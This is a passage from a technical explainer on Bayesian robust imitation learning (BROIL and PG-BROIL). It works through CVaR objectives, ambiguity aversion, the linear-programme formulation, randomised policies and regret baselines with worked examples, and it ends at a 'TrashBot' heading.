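An agent with λ = 0 and α = 0.9 crosses, because crossing has a CVaR of (0.02 × (−100) + 0.08 × 10) / 0.1 = −12, which is better than the detour's −15. Suppose a free test can show whether C is true. If C is true, the agent crosses. If the test rules out C, the probability of A rises to 4% and the CVaR of crossing falls to −34, so the agent takes the detour. Taking the test therefore leads to a 50% chance of a return of −15, so the plan has a CVaR of −15. This is worse than the −12 from crossing without the test, so the agent does better by its own measure if it refuses the test.

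An agent that maximises the mean loses nothing by taking the test. Crossing has a mean of 5.6 even after the test rules out C, so this agent crosses either way. The cautious agent still prefers to avoid the test even if it gives the mean a little weight, for any λ up to 0.47.

### The reply from ambiguity aversion

A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that people do not always behave as expected-utility theory requires. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because if it were below 50%, the probability of red would be above 50%, and betting on red from urn B would be better than either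 bet on urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that the person has too little information about urn B to form one prior, so she considers a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. She judges a bet on black by imagining that urn B is mostly red, and a bet on red by imagining that it is mostly black.

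They proved that preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Three are common in decision theory: the preferences are complete and transitive, they don't change abruptly, and an option that is at least as good in every case is at least as good overall. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, requires that if someone is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. The fifth is that mixing both options with the same certain outcome can't reverse a preference.

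Expected-utility theory makes the stronger assumption that mixing both options with *any* third option can't reverse a preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that this ignores hedging, since the third option might offset the risk of one option but not the other.

BROIL fits their theory. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study the same objective for an agent that knows the reward but not the environment's dynamics. They prove that it equals the lowest expected return over a set of probability distributions. In BROIL's notation, with λ as the weight on the mean, the set contains every distribution q that satisfies

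λpᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ(1 − λα)/(1 − α),

where pᵢ is the posterior probability of hypothesis i and the qᵢ sum to 1. This is the adversary from the dual form of CVaR with less freedom. At λ = 0, it can reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero, but a positive λ stops it from discarding any hypothesis completely.

For example, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the adversary must keep each probability between 0.5 and 5.5 times its original value. For the unknown ground, it raises the probabilities of −500 and −40 from 5% to 27.5% each and halves the others. The average is then −132.5, matching the score in the table.

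BROIL can also reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. It averages over the draw of the ball, which is a chance event, and gives extra weight to bad cases only for the contents of the urn. A bet on urn A is therefore worth $50. If every number of black balls in urn B from 0 to 100 is equally likely, then with λ = 0 and α = 0.9, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth about $4.55, the average over the worst 10% of cases.

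The reply shows that aversion to risk over rewards can follow consistent rules, but not that an agent ought to follow them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity aversion as widespread in real life but also as a violation of key rationality axioms. The debate is unsettled. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, note that several prominent researchers replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein.

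The reply also gives only weak support for the set of distributions that BROIL uses. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's account, the person considers a set because she can't form a single prior. BROIL starts from a single posterior and builds the set around it with fixed factors. If thousands of observations establish that a reward hypothesis has a probability of 10%, the adversary can increase that probability by the same factor as if the 10% were a guess. An agent that was cautious only because of ambiguity would use a smaller set when the 10% was well established.

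### The reply from distrust of the posterior

A more practical reason for caution is that the posterior may be wrong, since it depends on the prior, the assumed β and the choice of features. A user who doubts the probabilities can treat BROIL's score as a lower bound on the policy's expected return, which holds as long as the correct probabilities lie within the limits on q.

This makes the choice of λ and α a question about probabilities. At α = 0.95, the robot switches to the detour at a λ of about 0.95. The adversary can then raise the probability of a −500 return from 5% to about 9.7%, while the other probabilities fall by about 5%. Crossing then has a mean return of −20, the same as going around. The choice of route therefore depends on whether the user thinks the true chance of disaster could be nearly twice the posterior's estimate. The user can still treat −500 as the full measure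 of how bad the outcome is, so its severity isn't counted twice.

This reply is better than the one from ambiguity aversion because it identifies when caution makes sense. If the posterior is correct, there is no systematic error to guard against. Choosing the best of several uncertain options often disappoints, because the option that looks best tends to be one whose value the agent has overestimated. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. But if an agent averages returns over the correct posterior, the return it predicts for its chosen policy matches the true return on average. Lobo and colleagues prove a result of this kind for uncertain dynamics, and the same argument applies to uncertain rewards.

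In a simulation with five states and three actions, Lobo and colleagues compared this approach with two others. An agent that planned with the observed frequencies of each transition consistently got a lower return than it expected. Averaging the transition probabilities before planning reduced this shortfall slightly, while averaging the returns eliminated it. The simulation drew its true dynamics from the same prior that the agent used, so the results cover only the case where the posterior is correct.

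BROIL protects against only some errors in the posterior. It applies the same limits to every hypothesis, even if the user knows that one part of the prior is much less reliable. In that case, a more direct test is to change the doubtful part of the prior and check whether the best policy changes. BROIL also can't account for a hypothesis that the posterior leaves out.

Both the mean and CVaR compare returns across hypotheses, so they also need a common scale for the rewards. Brown and colleagues rescale every sampled vector of reward weights to length 1, a convention that doesn't measure how much the demonstrator cares. If a user trusts both the scale and the posterior, the objection from expected utility is convincing and λ should be 1. The more the user distrusts the probabilities, the more sense a lower λ makes.

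### Turning the objective into a linear programme

Once the user chooses λ and α, standard software can find the best policy exactly. The derivation follows LPAL's, with the policy's occupancy measure u as the main unknown.

1. **Require u to describe a possible policy.** Its entries can't be negative, and for every state s they must satisfy

   Σ u(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) u(s′,a′),

   where the first sum runs over actions and the second over all states s′ and actions a′. The term p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. These flow constraints are the same as in LPAL.

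2. **Write down the mean return.** Take N rewards r₁, …, r_N from the posterior, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. For a set of equally weighted samples, each probability is 1/N. The mean return is Σ pᵢrᵢᵀu, which is already linear in u.

3. **Write down CVaR.** Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is σ − Σ pᵢ(σ − rᵢᵀu)₊/(1 − α), maximised over the target σ. The shortfall (σ − rᵢᵀu)₊ is not linear, because it stays at zero once the return reaches σ.

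4. **Replace each shortfall with a new variable zᵢ.** Require zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢᵀu. Both constraints are linear.

The full programme is then to choose u, σ and z to

maximise λ Σ pᵢrᵢᵀu + (1 − λ)(σ − pᵀz/(1 − α)),

subject to the constraints in steps 1 and 4. A larger z lowers the score whenever λ is below 1, so the solver makes each zᵢ as small as the constraints allow, and the smallest allowed value is exactly the shortfall. When the robot crosses the unknown ground with σ = −40, for example, only the −500 hypothesis has a positive zᵢ, of 460.

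As in LPAL, the policy comes from dividing each entry of u by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = u(s,a) / Σ u(s,b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. If the total is zero, the policy never reaches that state and any action will do.

The minus sign before pᵀz is essential. With a plus sign, increasing any zᵢ that has a positive probability would raise the score without limit whenever λ is below 1, and the programme would have no solution. The paper's main text has the correct sign, but *Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the term as σ + pᵀz/(1 − α) in its detailed version of the programme, and Brown's thesis has the same plus sign. This is probably a printing error, since a solver could not have produced the reported policies from an unbounded programme.

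The programme requires known dynamics. A policy's occupancies u do not depend on the reward, so one set of occupancies serves for all N hypotheses, and the solution time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When the dynamics are uncertain, the same policy has a different occupancy measure under each hypothesis, and all of these measures must be constrained to correspond to one policy. Lobo and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard. Brown and colleagues point out that BROIL can use other convex measures of risk in place of CVaR, although the programme may then no longer be linear.

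### Why the best policy may be random

The division in the last step can give several actions a positive probability in the same state. Suppose a robot must cross either a left or a right patch of ground, one of which may hide a ditch. Falling in has a return of −100.

| Policy | Ditch on the left (10%) | Ditch on the right (10%) | No ditch (80%) | Mean | CVaR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | −100 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −100 |
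| Always right | 0 | −100 | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| Toss a coin | −50 | −50 | 0 | −10 | −50 |

All three policies have the same mean, but tossing a coin halves the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. BROIL therefore prefers the coin for every λ below 1. This is uncertainty aversion in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense, because the agent is indifferent between left and right but prefers a mixture of the two.

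Randomising helps here because the patches are dangerous under different hypotheses. It doesn't help in the unknown ground, because going around has the same return under every hypothesis. If the robot crosses with probability x, its mean and CVaR both change in proportion to x, so it does best by always crossing or always going around, unless the two score equally.

The coin toss does not make a single trip safer. The robot still has a 10% chance of falling into a ditch, and the penalty for falling is still 100. The table shows −50 because BROIL averages over the coin toss before measuring the spread between hypotheses. The toss does not help an owner who has only one robot and would lose it in the ditch.

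The average becomes meaningful over many trips. Suppose 100 robots cross the same ground at once, so none can learn from the others. If they all go left, there is a 10% chance that they all fall in, for a total loss of 10,000. If each tosses its own coin, there is a 20% chance that about half of them fall in, for a total loss of about 5,000. The expected loss is 1,000 either way, but with coin tosses a loss is twice as likely and about half as large.

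Lobo and colleagues note that randomising may also be unethical, as when choosing a patient's treatment outside a medical trial, and that it makes a deployed system harder to evaluate and diagnose. For uncertain dynamics, they give a way to find the best policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The method adds a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which makes the calculation too hard for all but small problems. In the two-patch example, a policy that doesn't randomise has a CVaR of −100, twice the loss of the random one.

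Brown and colleagues say that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour. A robot that chooses its path by tossing a coin could well conflict with those intuitions.

### Replacing machine parts

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a standard problem in which a factory has many machines with expensive parts. Each machine ages through four states, and in each state the agent can replace the parts or do nothing. The cost of replacing them follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution, with a low average but a small chance of a very high cost that grows more likely as the machine ages. A machine is equally likely to start in any of the four states, and the discount factor is 0.95.

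The experiment used no demonstrations. The agent drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior over costs and computed the best policy at α = 0.99 for different values of λ:

- With λ = 1, the agent never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average.
- As λ decreases, it replaces them with some probability.
- With λ = 0, it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always does so in the fourth.

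The policies with λ below 1 gave up only a little average return and had a much better CVaR than the policy that maximised the mean. This is the desired result when costs are low on average but occasionally high. The experiment tests only the planning part of BROIL, because the researchers gave the agent the distribution of costs it used to evaluate its policies. It does not test whether a posterior learned from demonstrations would describe the costs as well.

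A random policy also suits the factory. With many machines of the same age, a replacement probability of 50% can mean replacing half of them. The factory's total cost then stays close to the average that BROIL optimises, which would not be true for someone with a single machine.

At α = 0.99, the CVaR depends on only the worst 1% of the samples, or 20 reward functions. If the probability of a cost falls off exponentially beyond the VaR, the average of 20 such samples has a standard error of about 22% of its distance above the VaR. A different set of 2,000 samples could therefore give a noticeably different CVaR, and perhaps different replacement probabilities. The policy may also look safer than it is, because the solver optimised it for these particular 20 samples. Evaluating it on a large new set of samples would reveal such an error. At α = 0.9, the tail would contain 200 samples, so the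 estimate would be steadier but would depend less on the rarest costs.

### Runtime and the size of the tests

The linear programme itself is fast. On a laptop, Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 60 by 60 cells, or 3,600 states, in an average of 119 seconds. They also tested the machine problem with thousands of states and 200 reward hypotheses, and with 100 states and thousands of hypotheses. The solver finished within a few minutes in both cases.

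The BROIL paper cites a time of two hours for a grid of similar size from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). That method solves a different problem, in which the reward is known and the risk comes from chance events along the way. The comparison therefore shows that uncertainty about the reward is relatively easy to plan for, not that BROIL is faster at the same task.

The 119 seconds also exclude the time it takes to obtain the posterior, which can be far longer. At PolicyWalk's speed on a grid of only 144 cells, 2,000 effectively independent samples would take more than five days. ValueWalk is much faster, but for large tasks obtaining the posterior is still likely to be the bottleneck. The programme also needs one variable for every state-action pair, so it can't handle continuous states directly.

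All four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues agreed that it should be accepted, but they wanted larger tests. One called the experiments "a bit toy and small-scale" and doubted that CVaR was the best way to adjust an agent's caution. Two raised the problem of a wrong prior or posterior. Another asked how sampling errors would affect the final policy. These errors matter most when the tail consists of only a few samples.

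The runtime tests show that the solver can handle thousands of states, but they don't measure whether its policies work well in a realistic task. One reviewer pointed out that the difficulty of inferring a posterior was no reason to avoid such a test. The researchers could have written a distribution over rewards by hand, or learned one in a small environment and used it to plan in a much larger environment.

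## Absolute return or regret against the demonstrator

CVaR averages a policy's returns over the reward hypotheses under which it does worst. Finding those hypotheses requires comparing returns under different rewards, and the demonstrations may give no basis for that comparison. Brown and colleagues therefore describe two versions of BROIL. The absolute version measures a policy by its return, and the regret version measures it by how far its return is above or below the demonstrator's.

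### A harmless change that reverses the choice

Suppose an agent must choose between policies A and B, two reward hypotheses are equally likely, and α is 0.5. The worst half of the probability is then one of the two hypotheses, so a policy's CVaR is the lower of its two returns.

| Policy | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | CVaR | Hypothesis 2 plus 20 | New CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
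| B | 2 | −5 | −5 | 15 | 2 |
| Demonstrator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

At first, A has a better CVaR than B. If we then add 2 to every reward under hypothesis 2, every return under it rises by 20, given γ = 0.9 and a task that never ends. This doesn't change which policy is best under hypothesis 2. The likelihood of the demonstrations also stays the same, because all the Q-values rise by 20 and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator responds only to the differences between them. If the prior gives the shifted hypothesis the same probability as the original, the two hypotheses still have a probability of 50% each. But B now has the better CVaR, because hypothesis 2 is no longer its bad case.

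Comparing mean returns avoids this problem, because the change raises both policies' means by 10 and A stays 6.5 ahead. The choice of zero under each hypothesis therefore matters only to an agent with λ below 1.

More evidence about preferences would not determine the zero point of the returns. Skalse and colleagues considered someone whose preferences between all possible gambles over paths are known exactly. Even then, every return could be shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive factor without changing those preferences. Economists face a similar difficulty when comparing one person's utility with another's.

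### Subtracting the demonstrator's return

Baseline regret is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis:

ψ(π, r) = uᵀr − u_Eᵀr = (u − u_E)ᵀr,

where u_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Despite the name, a higher value is better, and a positive one means that the policy beats the demonstrator. The table applies it to the same example.

| Form of hypothesis 2 | A's regret under hypotheses 1 and 2 | B's regret under hypotheses 1 and 2 | Better CVaR |
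|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1, 10 | 1, −5 | A |
| Plus 20 | −1, 10 | 1, −5 | A |
| Times 0.1 | −1, 1 | 1, −0.5 | B |

Adding 20 no longer matters, because it raises the demonstrator's return as much as the policy's. In general, adding a constant c to every reward changes the regret by c times the difference between the totals of u and u_E. In an endless task, every occupancy measure has the same total, 1/(1 − γ), so the regret does not change.

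Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, cancels for a similar reason. The flow constraints say that the discounted occupancy flowing into a state equals the state's total occupancy minus the probability p₀ of starting there. Using this to replace the inflow gives

Σ u(s,a) [γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] = −Σ p₀(s) Φ(s).

The right side doesn't contain u, so shaping changes the returns of the policy and the demonstrator by the same amount, as long as both start from the same distribution and run for the same horizon.

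The cancellation fails if the robot and the demonstrator start in different places. Suppose the robot crosses a carpet tile and then a stone tile to reach its charger, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9. If the demonstrator starts on the stone, the robot's regret is −1.9 − (−1) = −0.9. Shaping with a potential of 10 on the stone lowers the demonstrator's return to −11 but leaves the robot's at −1.9, so the regret rises to 9.1 even though neither has changed its behaviour.

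A recording that stops early causes a similar error. With γ = 0.95, the occupancies add up to 20 in an endless task but only 12.8 in a 20-step recording, so adding 1 to every reward raises the regret by 7.2.

These errors can occur because the learner rarely knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Brown and colleagues estimate her feature counts by averaging the discounted features along the recorded paths, then subtract her estimated return from the learner's under each sampled reward. Her estimated return is a fixed number for each hypothesis, so the problem remains a linear programme. At λ = 1, the subtraction does not affect the choice of policy, because it shifts every policy's mean by the same amount. At lower values of λ, an error in the estimate can change which hypotheses count as bad cases.

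In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), including Brown and Petrik, criticise such estimates because they depend on where the demonstrations start. Someone teaching a robot may also concentrate on the difficult parts of the task, or show single actions instead of whole paths. Their method considers every policy that takes the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated states, and compares the agent with the policy least favourable to it. All these policies start from the same distribution as the agent, so reward shifts and shaping cancel. But ROIL also optimises for the worst-case reward instead of weighting rewards by a posterior.

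Baseline regret also changes what counts as safe. If the agent and the demonstrator would both lose 100 under some hypothesis, the regret is zero and the hypothesis looks harmless. This is reasonable when the user would accept whatever the demonstrator does, but not when the user wants to avoid a loss that the demonstrator also risks.

### Why the scale still matters

Multiplying all the rewards of hypothesis 2 by 0.1 doesn't change which policy is best under it, but it makes the regret version switch from A to B. B's loss against the demonstrator shrinks from 5 to 0.5, which is smaller than A's loss of 1 under hypothesis 1. Subtracting a reference return sets the zero point of the returns but not their scale.

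The mean has the same weakness. After the multiplication, A's mean return is 0.5 and B's is 0.75, so even an agent with λ = 1 switches to B. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) makes a related point about measuring how well a reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour. Doubling the reward doubles the demonstrator's loss compared with the best policy, so these losses can be compared only between rewards on the same scale.

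The learner can infer the scale of the rewards from the demonstrator's mistakes only if it knows β, because multiplying the rewards by 0.1 affects her choices exactly as reducing β from 10 to 1 does.

The usual solution is to give every reward the same size. Brown and colleagues rescale each sampled weight vector to length 1, so that its squared weights sum to 1. They justify this by noting that scaling a reward doesn't change its own optimal policy, though it does affect which policy is best for a mixture of rewards. Doko and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute weights to 1, which gives the same hypotheses different relative sizes.

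Rescaling can reverse the agent's choice, as the example of two red cells and six white ones shows. A white cell has a penalty of 1, and a red cell has a penalty of either 1 or 15. After rescaling to length 1, the white and red penalties are 0.71 and 0.71 if the original red penalty is 1, and 0.07 and 1.00 if it is 15.

| Route | Original return if red costs 1 | Original return if red costs 15 | Rescaled return if red costs 1 | Rescaled return if red costs 15 |
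|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, two red cells | −2 | −30 | −1.41 | −2.00 |
| Detour, six white cells | −6 | −6 | −4.24 | −0.40 |

The detour has the better worst-case return with the original numbers, but the short route does with the rescaled ones. Rescaling turned "red is ruinous" into "red is bad and white has almost no penalty", so the worst case is now a long walk over white cells.

Fixing the length means assuming that the demonstrator's preferences have the same overall strength under every hypothesis. The result also depends on the units of the features. Counting red cells in tens instead of ones would multiply the red weight by ten, and rescaling to the fixed length would then shrink the other weights much further.

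Another option is to rescale the rewards so that the gap between the best policy and a random one is the same under every hypothesis, as Trinh and colleagues do when they measure whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations. But this gives a hypothesis under which the choice of policy hardly matters as much weight as one under which the robot could destroy itself. A better option is to set the scale using something whose value the user already knows. If crossing a white cell always uses one unit of battery, and a unit of battery always matters equally, the weight on white can be −1 under every hypothesis, as it was before rescaling.

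### Regret against the best policy

The reference policy can also be the best one for each reward. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define regret as the best possible return under a reward minus the policy's return, so here lower is better. They look for the policy whose largest regret over all admissible rewards is smallest. If this largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any of those rewards.

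In the two-hypothesis example, suppose the agent can choose only A or B and can't mix them. The best return is then 2 under hypothesis 1 and 10 under hypothesis 2. A has a regret of 2 under hypothesis 1 and none under hypothesis 2, while B has none under hypothesis 1 and 15 under hypothesis 2. The agent chooses A because its largest regret is smaller. Adding 20 to the returns under hypothesis 2 doesn't change this choice, but multiplying them by 0.1 reduces B's largest regret to 1.5, so the agent switches to B. The scale problem therefore remains.

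Measuring regret against the best policy avoids having to estimate what the demonstrator did. The best policy also starts where the agent starts, so shifts and shaping always cancel. The agent's gain over the demonstrator equals the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy minus the agent's own shortfall. If the demonstrator is nearly optimal under every plausible reward and starts in the same place as the agent, the two kinds of regret almost agree. If she is far from optimal under some reward, baseline regret counts her mistakes in the agent's favour.

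Lazzati and Metelli treat planning and imitation as different tasks. The planning loss is the shortfall from the best policy's return. The imitation loss is the absolute difference between the agent's return and the demonstrator's, so outperforming the demonstrator counts as an error, whereas BROIL treats it as a gain.

Regan and Boutilier argue that worst-case return makes an agent too conservative, because it penalises a policy for a reward under which every policy does badly. Regret penalises a policy only if another would have done better under the same reward. They tested this on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, in which the agent knew only upper and lower limits on each of the 50 rewards. It could narrow these limits by asking whether a reward was at least a certain value.

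The policies that minimised the largest regret lost much less under the true reward than those that maximised the worst-case return. When it asked about the rewards that mattered most to the current solution, the regret-based agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the limits, remaining. Part of the advantage came from better questions. In a larger problem of assigning resources to servers, the regret-based agent asked about roughly 12% of the 900 rewards, while the agent using worst-case return asked about roughly 68%.

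The drawback is computing time. With a continuous range of rewards, the search for the worst one needs a binary variable for every state and action, so Regan and Boutilier could find exact solutions only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

BROIL avoids this difficulty because it works with a finite list of sampled rewards. The best return under each sample is a fixed number, so subtracting it instead of the demonstrator's return would keep the programme linear. Bayesian IRL often has to solve for each sample's optimal policy anyway to compute the likelihood.

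### Inverse reward design and the lava example

The same problem arises when the evidence is a reward that someone wrote by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for these kinds of ground and tests it where there is no lava. If the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight through, because her reward gives lava no meaningful value.

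Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted, and assumes that she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that she would write a given reward if her true weights were w is proportional to

exp(β wᵀφ),

where φ holds the average feature counts of a robot that follows the written reward in training. There is no lava in training, so φ has a zero for lava and the likelihood doesn't depend on its weight. The posterior for lava is therefore as wide as the prior, provided the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. The robot then plans for the worst weights in a set of samples from the posterior.

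Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this fails without a reference point. Suppose the robot can cross the lava or go around it, and someone has encoded the features so that crossing has a zero for each of them. Crossing then has a return of 0 under every sample. Going around has a negative worst-case return if even one sample favours crossing, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. Encoding the features so that going around has the zeros would make it go around in the same circumstances. They tried three reference points:

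- **The initial state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The average features from training.** The robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- **The total reward available.** The robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(wᵀf) over all paths, where f holds a path's features. It then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

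The average features from training worked best as the reference. This reference is close to BROIL's baseline, but it uses the robot's own behaviour in training instead of the demonstrator's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it did well because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a similar path that avoided the lava. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

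In the main inverse reward design experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava much more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical measurements of each cell. It still did well if Alice's reward used those measurements directly, but less well if a classifier first had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target.

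The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Familiar behaviour is a useful reference when the unfamiliar is mostly dangerous, but relying on it can make the robot miss opportunities.

### One ambiguous demonstration

Brown and colleagues compared both versions of BROIL in their grid of red and white cells. The only demonstration stays on white cells, and the short route from the top right crosses red ones. The learner drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior with β = 10, each with a weight vector of length 1. Both α and the discount factor were 0.95.

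| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| BROIL, absolute return, λ = 0 | takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| BROIL, baseline regret, λ = 0 | avoids red completely |
| BROIL, baseline regret, higher λ | becomes more willing to cross red |
| BROIL, either version, λ = 1 | takes a shortcut through red cells |
| Maximum entropy IRL | moves very randomly, sometimes crossing red and sometimes moving away from the exit |
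| LPAL | avoids red but moves very randomly and doesn't always leave quickly |

The absolute version crosses red even when it considers only the bad cases. Brown and colleagues explain that it also has to account for rewards under which white is bad and red only slightly worse. The same effect appears in the rescaled route example, where the short route has the better worst-case return.

Suppose the demonstrator in the route example crossed six white cells. Relative to her, the detour neither gains nor loses under either hypothesis, while the short route gains 2.83 if red is only as bad as white and loses 1.60 if red is far worse. The regret version therefore takes the detour. Because the baseline is her long path over white cells, only red can produce a loss.

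The reason for using regret applies only partly in the grid. The agent has to act from cells where the demonstrator did not start, so shaping may not cancel. Because the task ends at the exit, adding a constant to the reward at every step can also affect the regret. In this experiment, choosing between absolute return and regret mainly means choosing what to treat as normal.

LPAL wanders because it tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts. If the demonstrator crossed six white cells, her discounted count for white is 5.3. An agent that can leave after three white cells would have a count of only 2.9 if it did so, and lingering can reduce this mismatch.

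This result depends on Brown and colleagues dropping LPAL's requirement to mark each feature as good or bad in advance. If both colours were marked as bad, the agent would not be penalised for visiting fewer white cells than the demonstrator, so it would have no reason to linger just to match the count. They dropped the requirement because BROIL has to infer the signs from the demonstration. This gives both methods the same information, but the experiment doesn't show how LPAL performs when a user can supply the signs.

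The comparison with maximum entropy IRL also mixes the effect of ignoring risk with the effect of acting randomly. The maximum entropy policy chooses actions at random by design, so it wastes steps however it treats risk. BROIL with λ = 1 is a better example of an agent that ignores risk, and it goes to the exit without wandering.

Brown and colleagues scored each policy by its return and baseline regret under the sampled rewards. Both versions of BROIL did much better than the two older methods. The absolute version had the most even returns across reward hypotheses, while the regret version did better relative to the demonstrator in the worst cases. The regret version also achieved a better combination of mean and CVaR than either older method over the range of λ.

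BROIL could not have done worse than LPAL or maximum entropy IRL on that last measure. For each λ, it finds the policy with the best weighted sum of mean and CVaR on the same samples, and it could have chosen either of their policies. The experiment can therefore show how large the gap is, but not whether BROIL would do better under the demonstrator's true reward.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Brown and colleagues approved of scoring without a single true reward because it kept the analysis fair and clear. This is reasonable for an example meant to illustrate the method, since any one true reward would have favoured either crossing red or avoiding it. Sampling error is a minor concern because the two weights form a vector of length 1, which leaves only one number to estimate, and the worst 5% still contains 100 samples. A stronger test would draw many true rewards, generate demonstrations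 from each, and score every method on the reward used to generate its demonstrations.

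## Policy gradients for large tasks, and the evidence that hedging helps

BROIL's linear programme needs known transition probabilities and a finite list of states, which rules out many robot tasks. A two-joint robot arm reaching for a goal on a table has at least six continuous coordinates (two joint angles, two joint speeds and two for the goal's position). Dividing each into 10 steps gives a million states, and every further coordinate multiplies that number by 10.

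PG-BROIL, the method of Javed and colleagues, keeps BROIL's objective but replaces the linear programme with a policy gradient. The agent runs a neural network policy, sees which actions turned out well, and adjusts the network's parameters to make those actions more probable. This requires a simulator or the real task to practise in, but no transition probabilities. Unlike the linear programme, which always finds the best policy for its sampled rewards, a policy gradient can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves.

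### One round of training

Each round of PG-BROIL has five steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the paths.
2. Score every path under each of the N reward hypotheses. The average score under hypothesis i estimates the policy's return vᵢ. The same paths serve for every hypothesis, so hedging takes more arithmetic but no more practice.
3. Find σ, the target in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, by trying each of the N values vᵢ.
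4. Compute a weight w for every action on the recorded paths.
5. Adjust the parameters to make actions with a positive weight more probable and actions with a negative weight less probable.

The weight in step 4 is

w = Σ pᵢΦᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) × [vᵢ ≤ σ]),

where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. Φᵢ is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is under that hypothesis than what the policy usually does in the same state. The square bracket equals 1 if the policy's return under hypothesis i is at or below σ, and 0 otherwise.

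At λ = 1, the second term vanishes and w is the action's advantage under the mean reward, so PG-BROIL becomes an ordinary policy gradient on that reward. At λ = 0, the agent learns only from the hypotheses under which the current policy does badly. As the policy improves under one of these hypotheses, another may replace it.

If the robot at the edge of the unknown ground currently crosses half the time and otherwise goes around for a return of 0, crossing has an advantage of −250, −20, 0, 20 or 25, which is half the value of the ground under each hypothesis. At α = 0.96, which Javed and colleagues used for this task, σ is −250, so only the worst hypothesis counts as a bad case.

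| λ | Factor on the worst hypothesis | Factor on the others | Weight on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.5 | −155 |
| 0 | 25 | 0 | −312.5 |

The robot learns to cross more often at λ = 1 and less often at the other two settings. The factor of 25 is slightly too large because the worst hypothesis has a probability of 5%, but only the worst 4% belongs in the tail. The exact factor would be 20. The formula counts the hypothesis at σ in full even if only part of it belongs in the tail, which can make the policy more cautious than the chosen λ implies.

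PG-BROIL can also use baseline regret, which affects only which hypotheses count as bad cases, but the experiments used absolute return.

### Tests with a known distribution of rewards

Javed and colleagues first gave the agent a distribution over rewards, without any demonstrations, in three simulated tasks.

- **A pole on a cart.** The reward is the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number b, which has seven equally likely values from −1 to 0.2. Moving left pays on average but loses if b is 0.2, while staying in the centre earns nothing under any hypothesis. Lower values of λ gave up average return for a better CVaR.
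- **The unknown ground.** With a high λ, the robot drove straight across. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the ground, and with a low λ it avoided the ground almost completely.
- **A robot arm.** A region of the table has an 80% chance of giving a bonus of 2, a 10% chance of giving a penalty of 2 and a 10% chance of making no difference. The arm entered it less often as λ fell.

On the unknown ground, the policy trained at λ = 0 had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Training at λ = 0 optimises only CVaR, so it should have found a policy at least as good as the λ = 0.2 one, but it didn't. Javed and colleagues suspect this happened because hypotheses enter and leave the tail abruptly. They tried a smooth measure of risk instead, but obtained similar results.

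These tests show that λ has the intended effect in tasks too large for the linear programme, but not whether hedging helps when the agent has to learn the distribution.

### TrashBot

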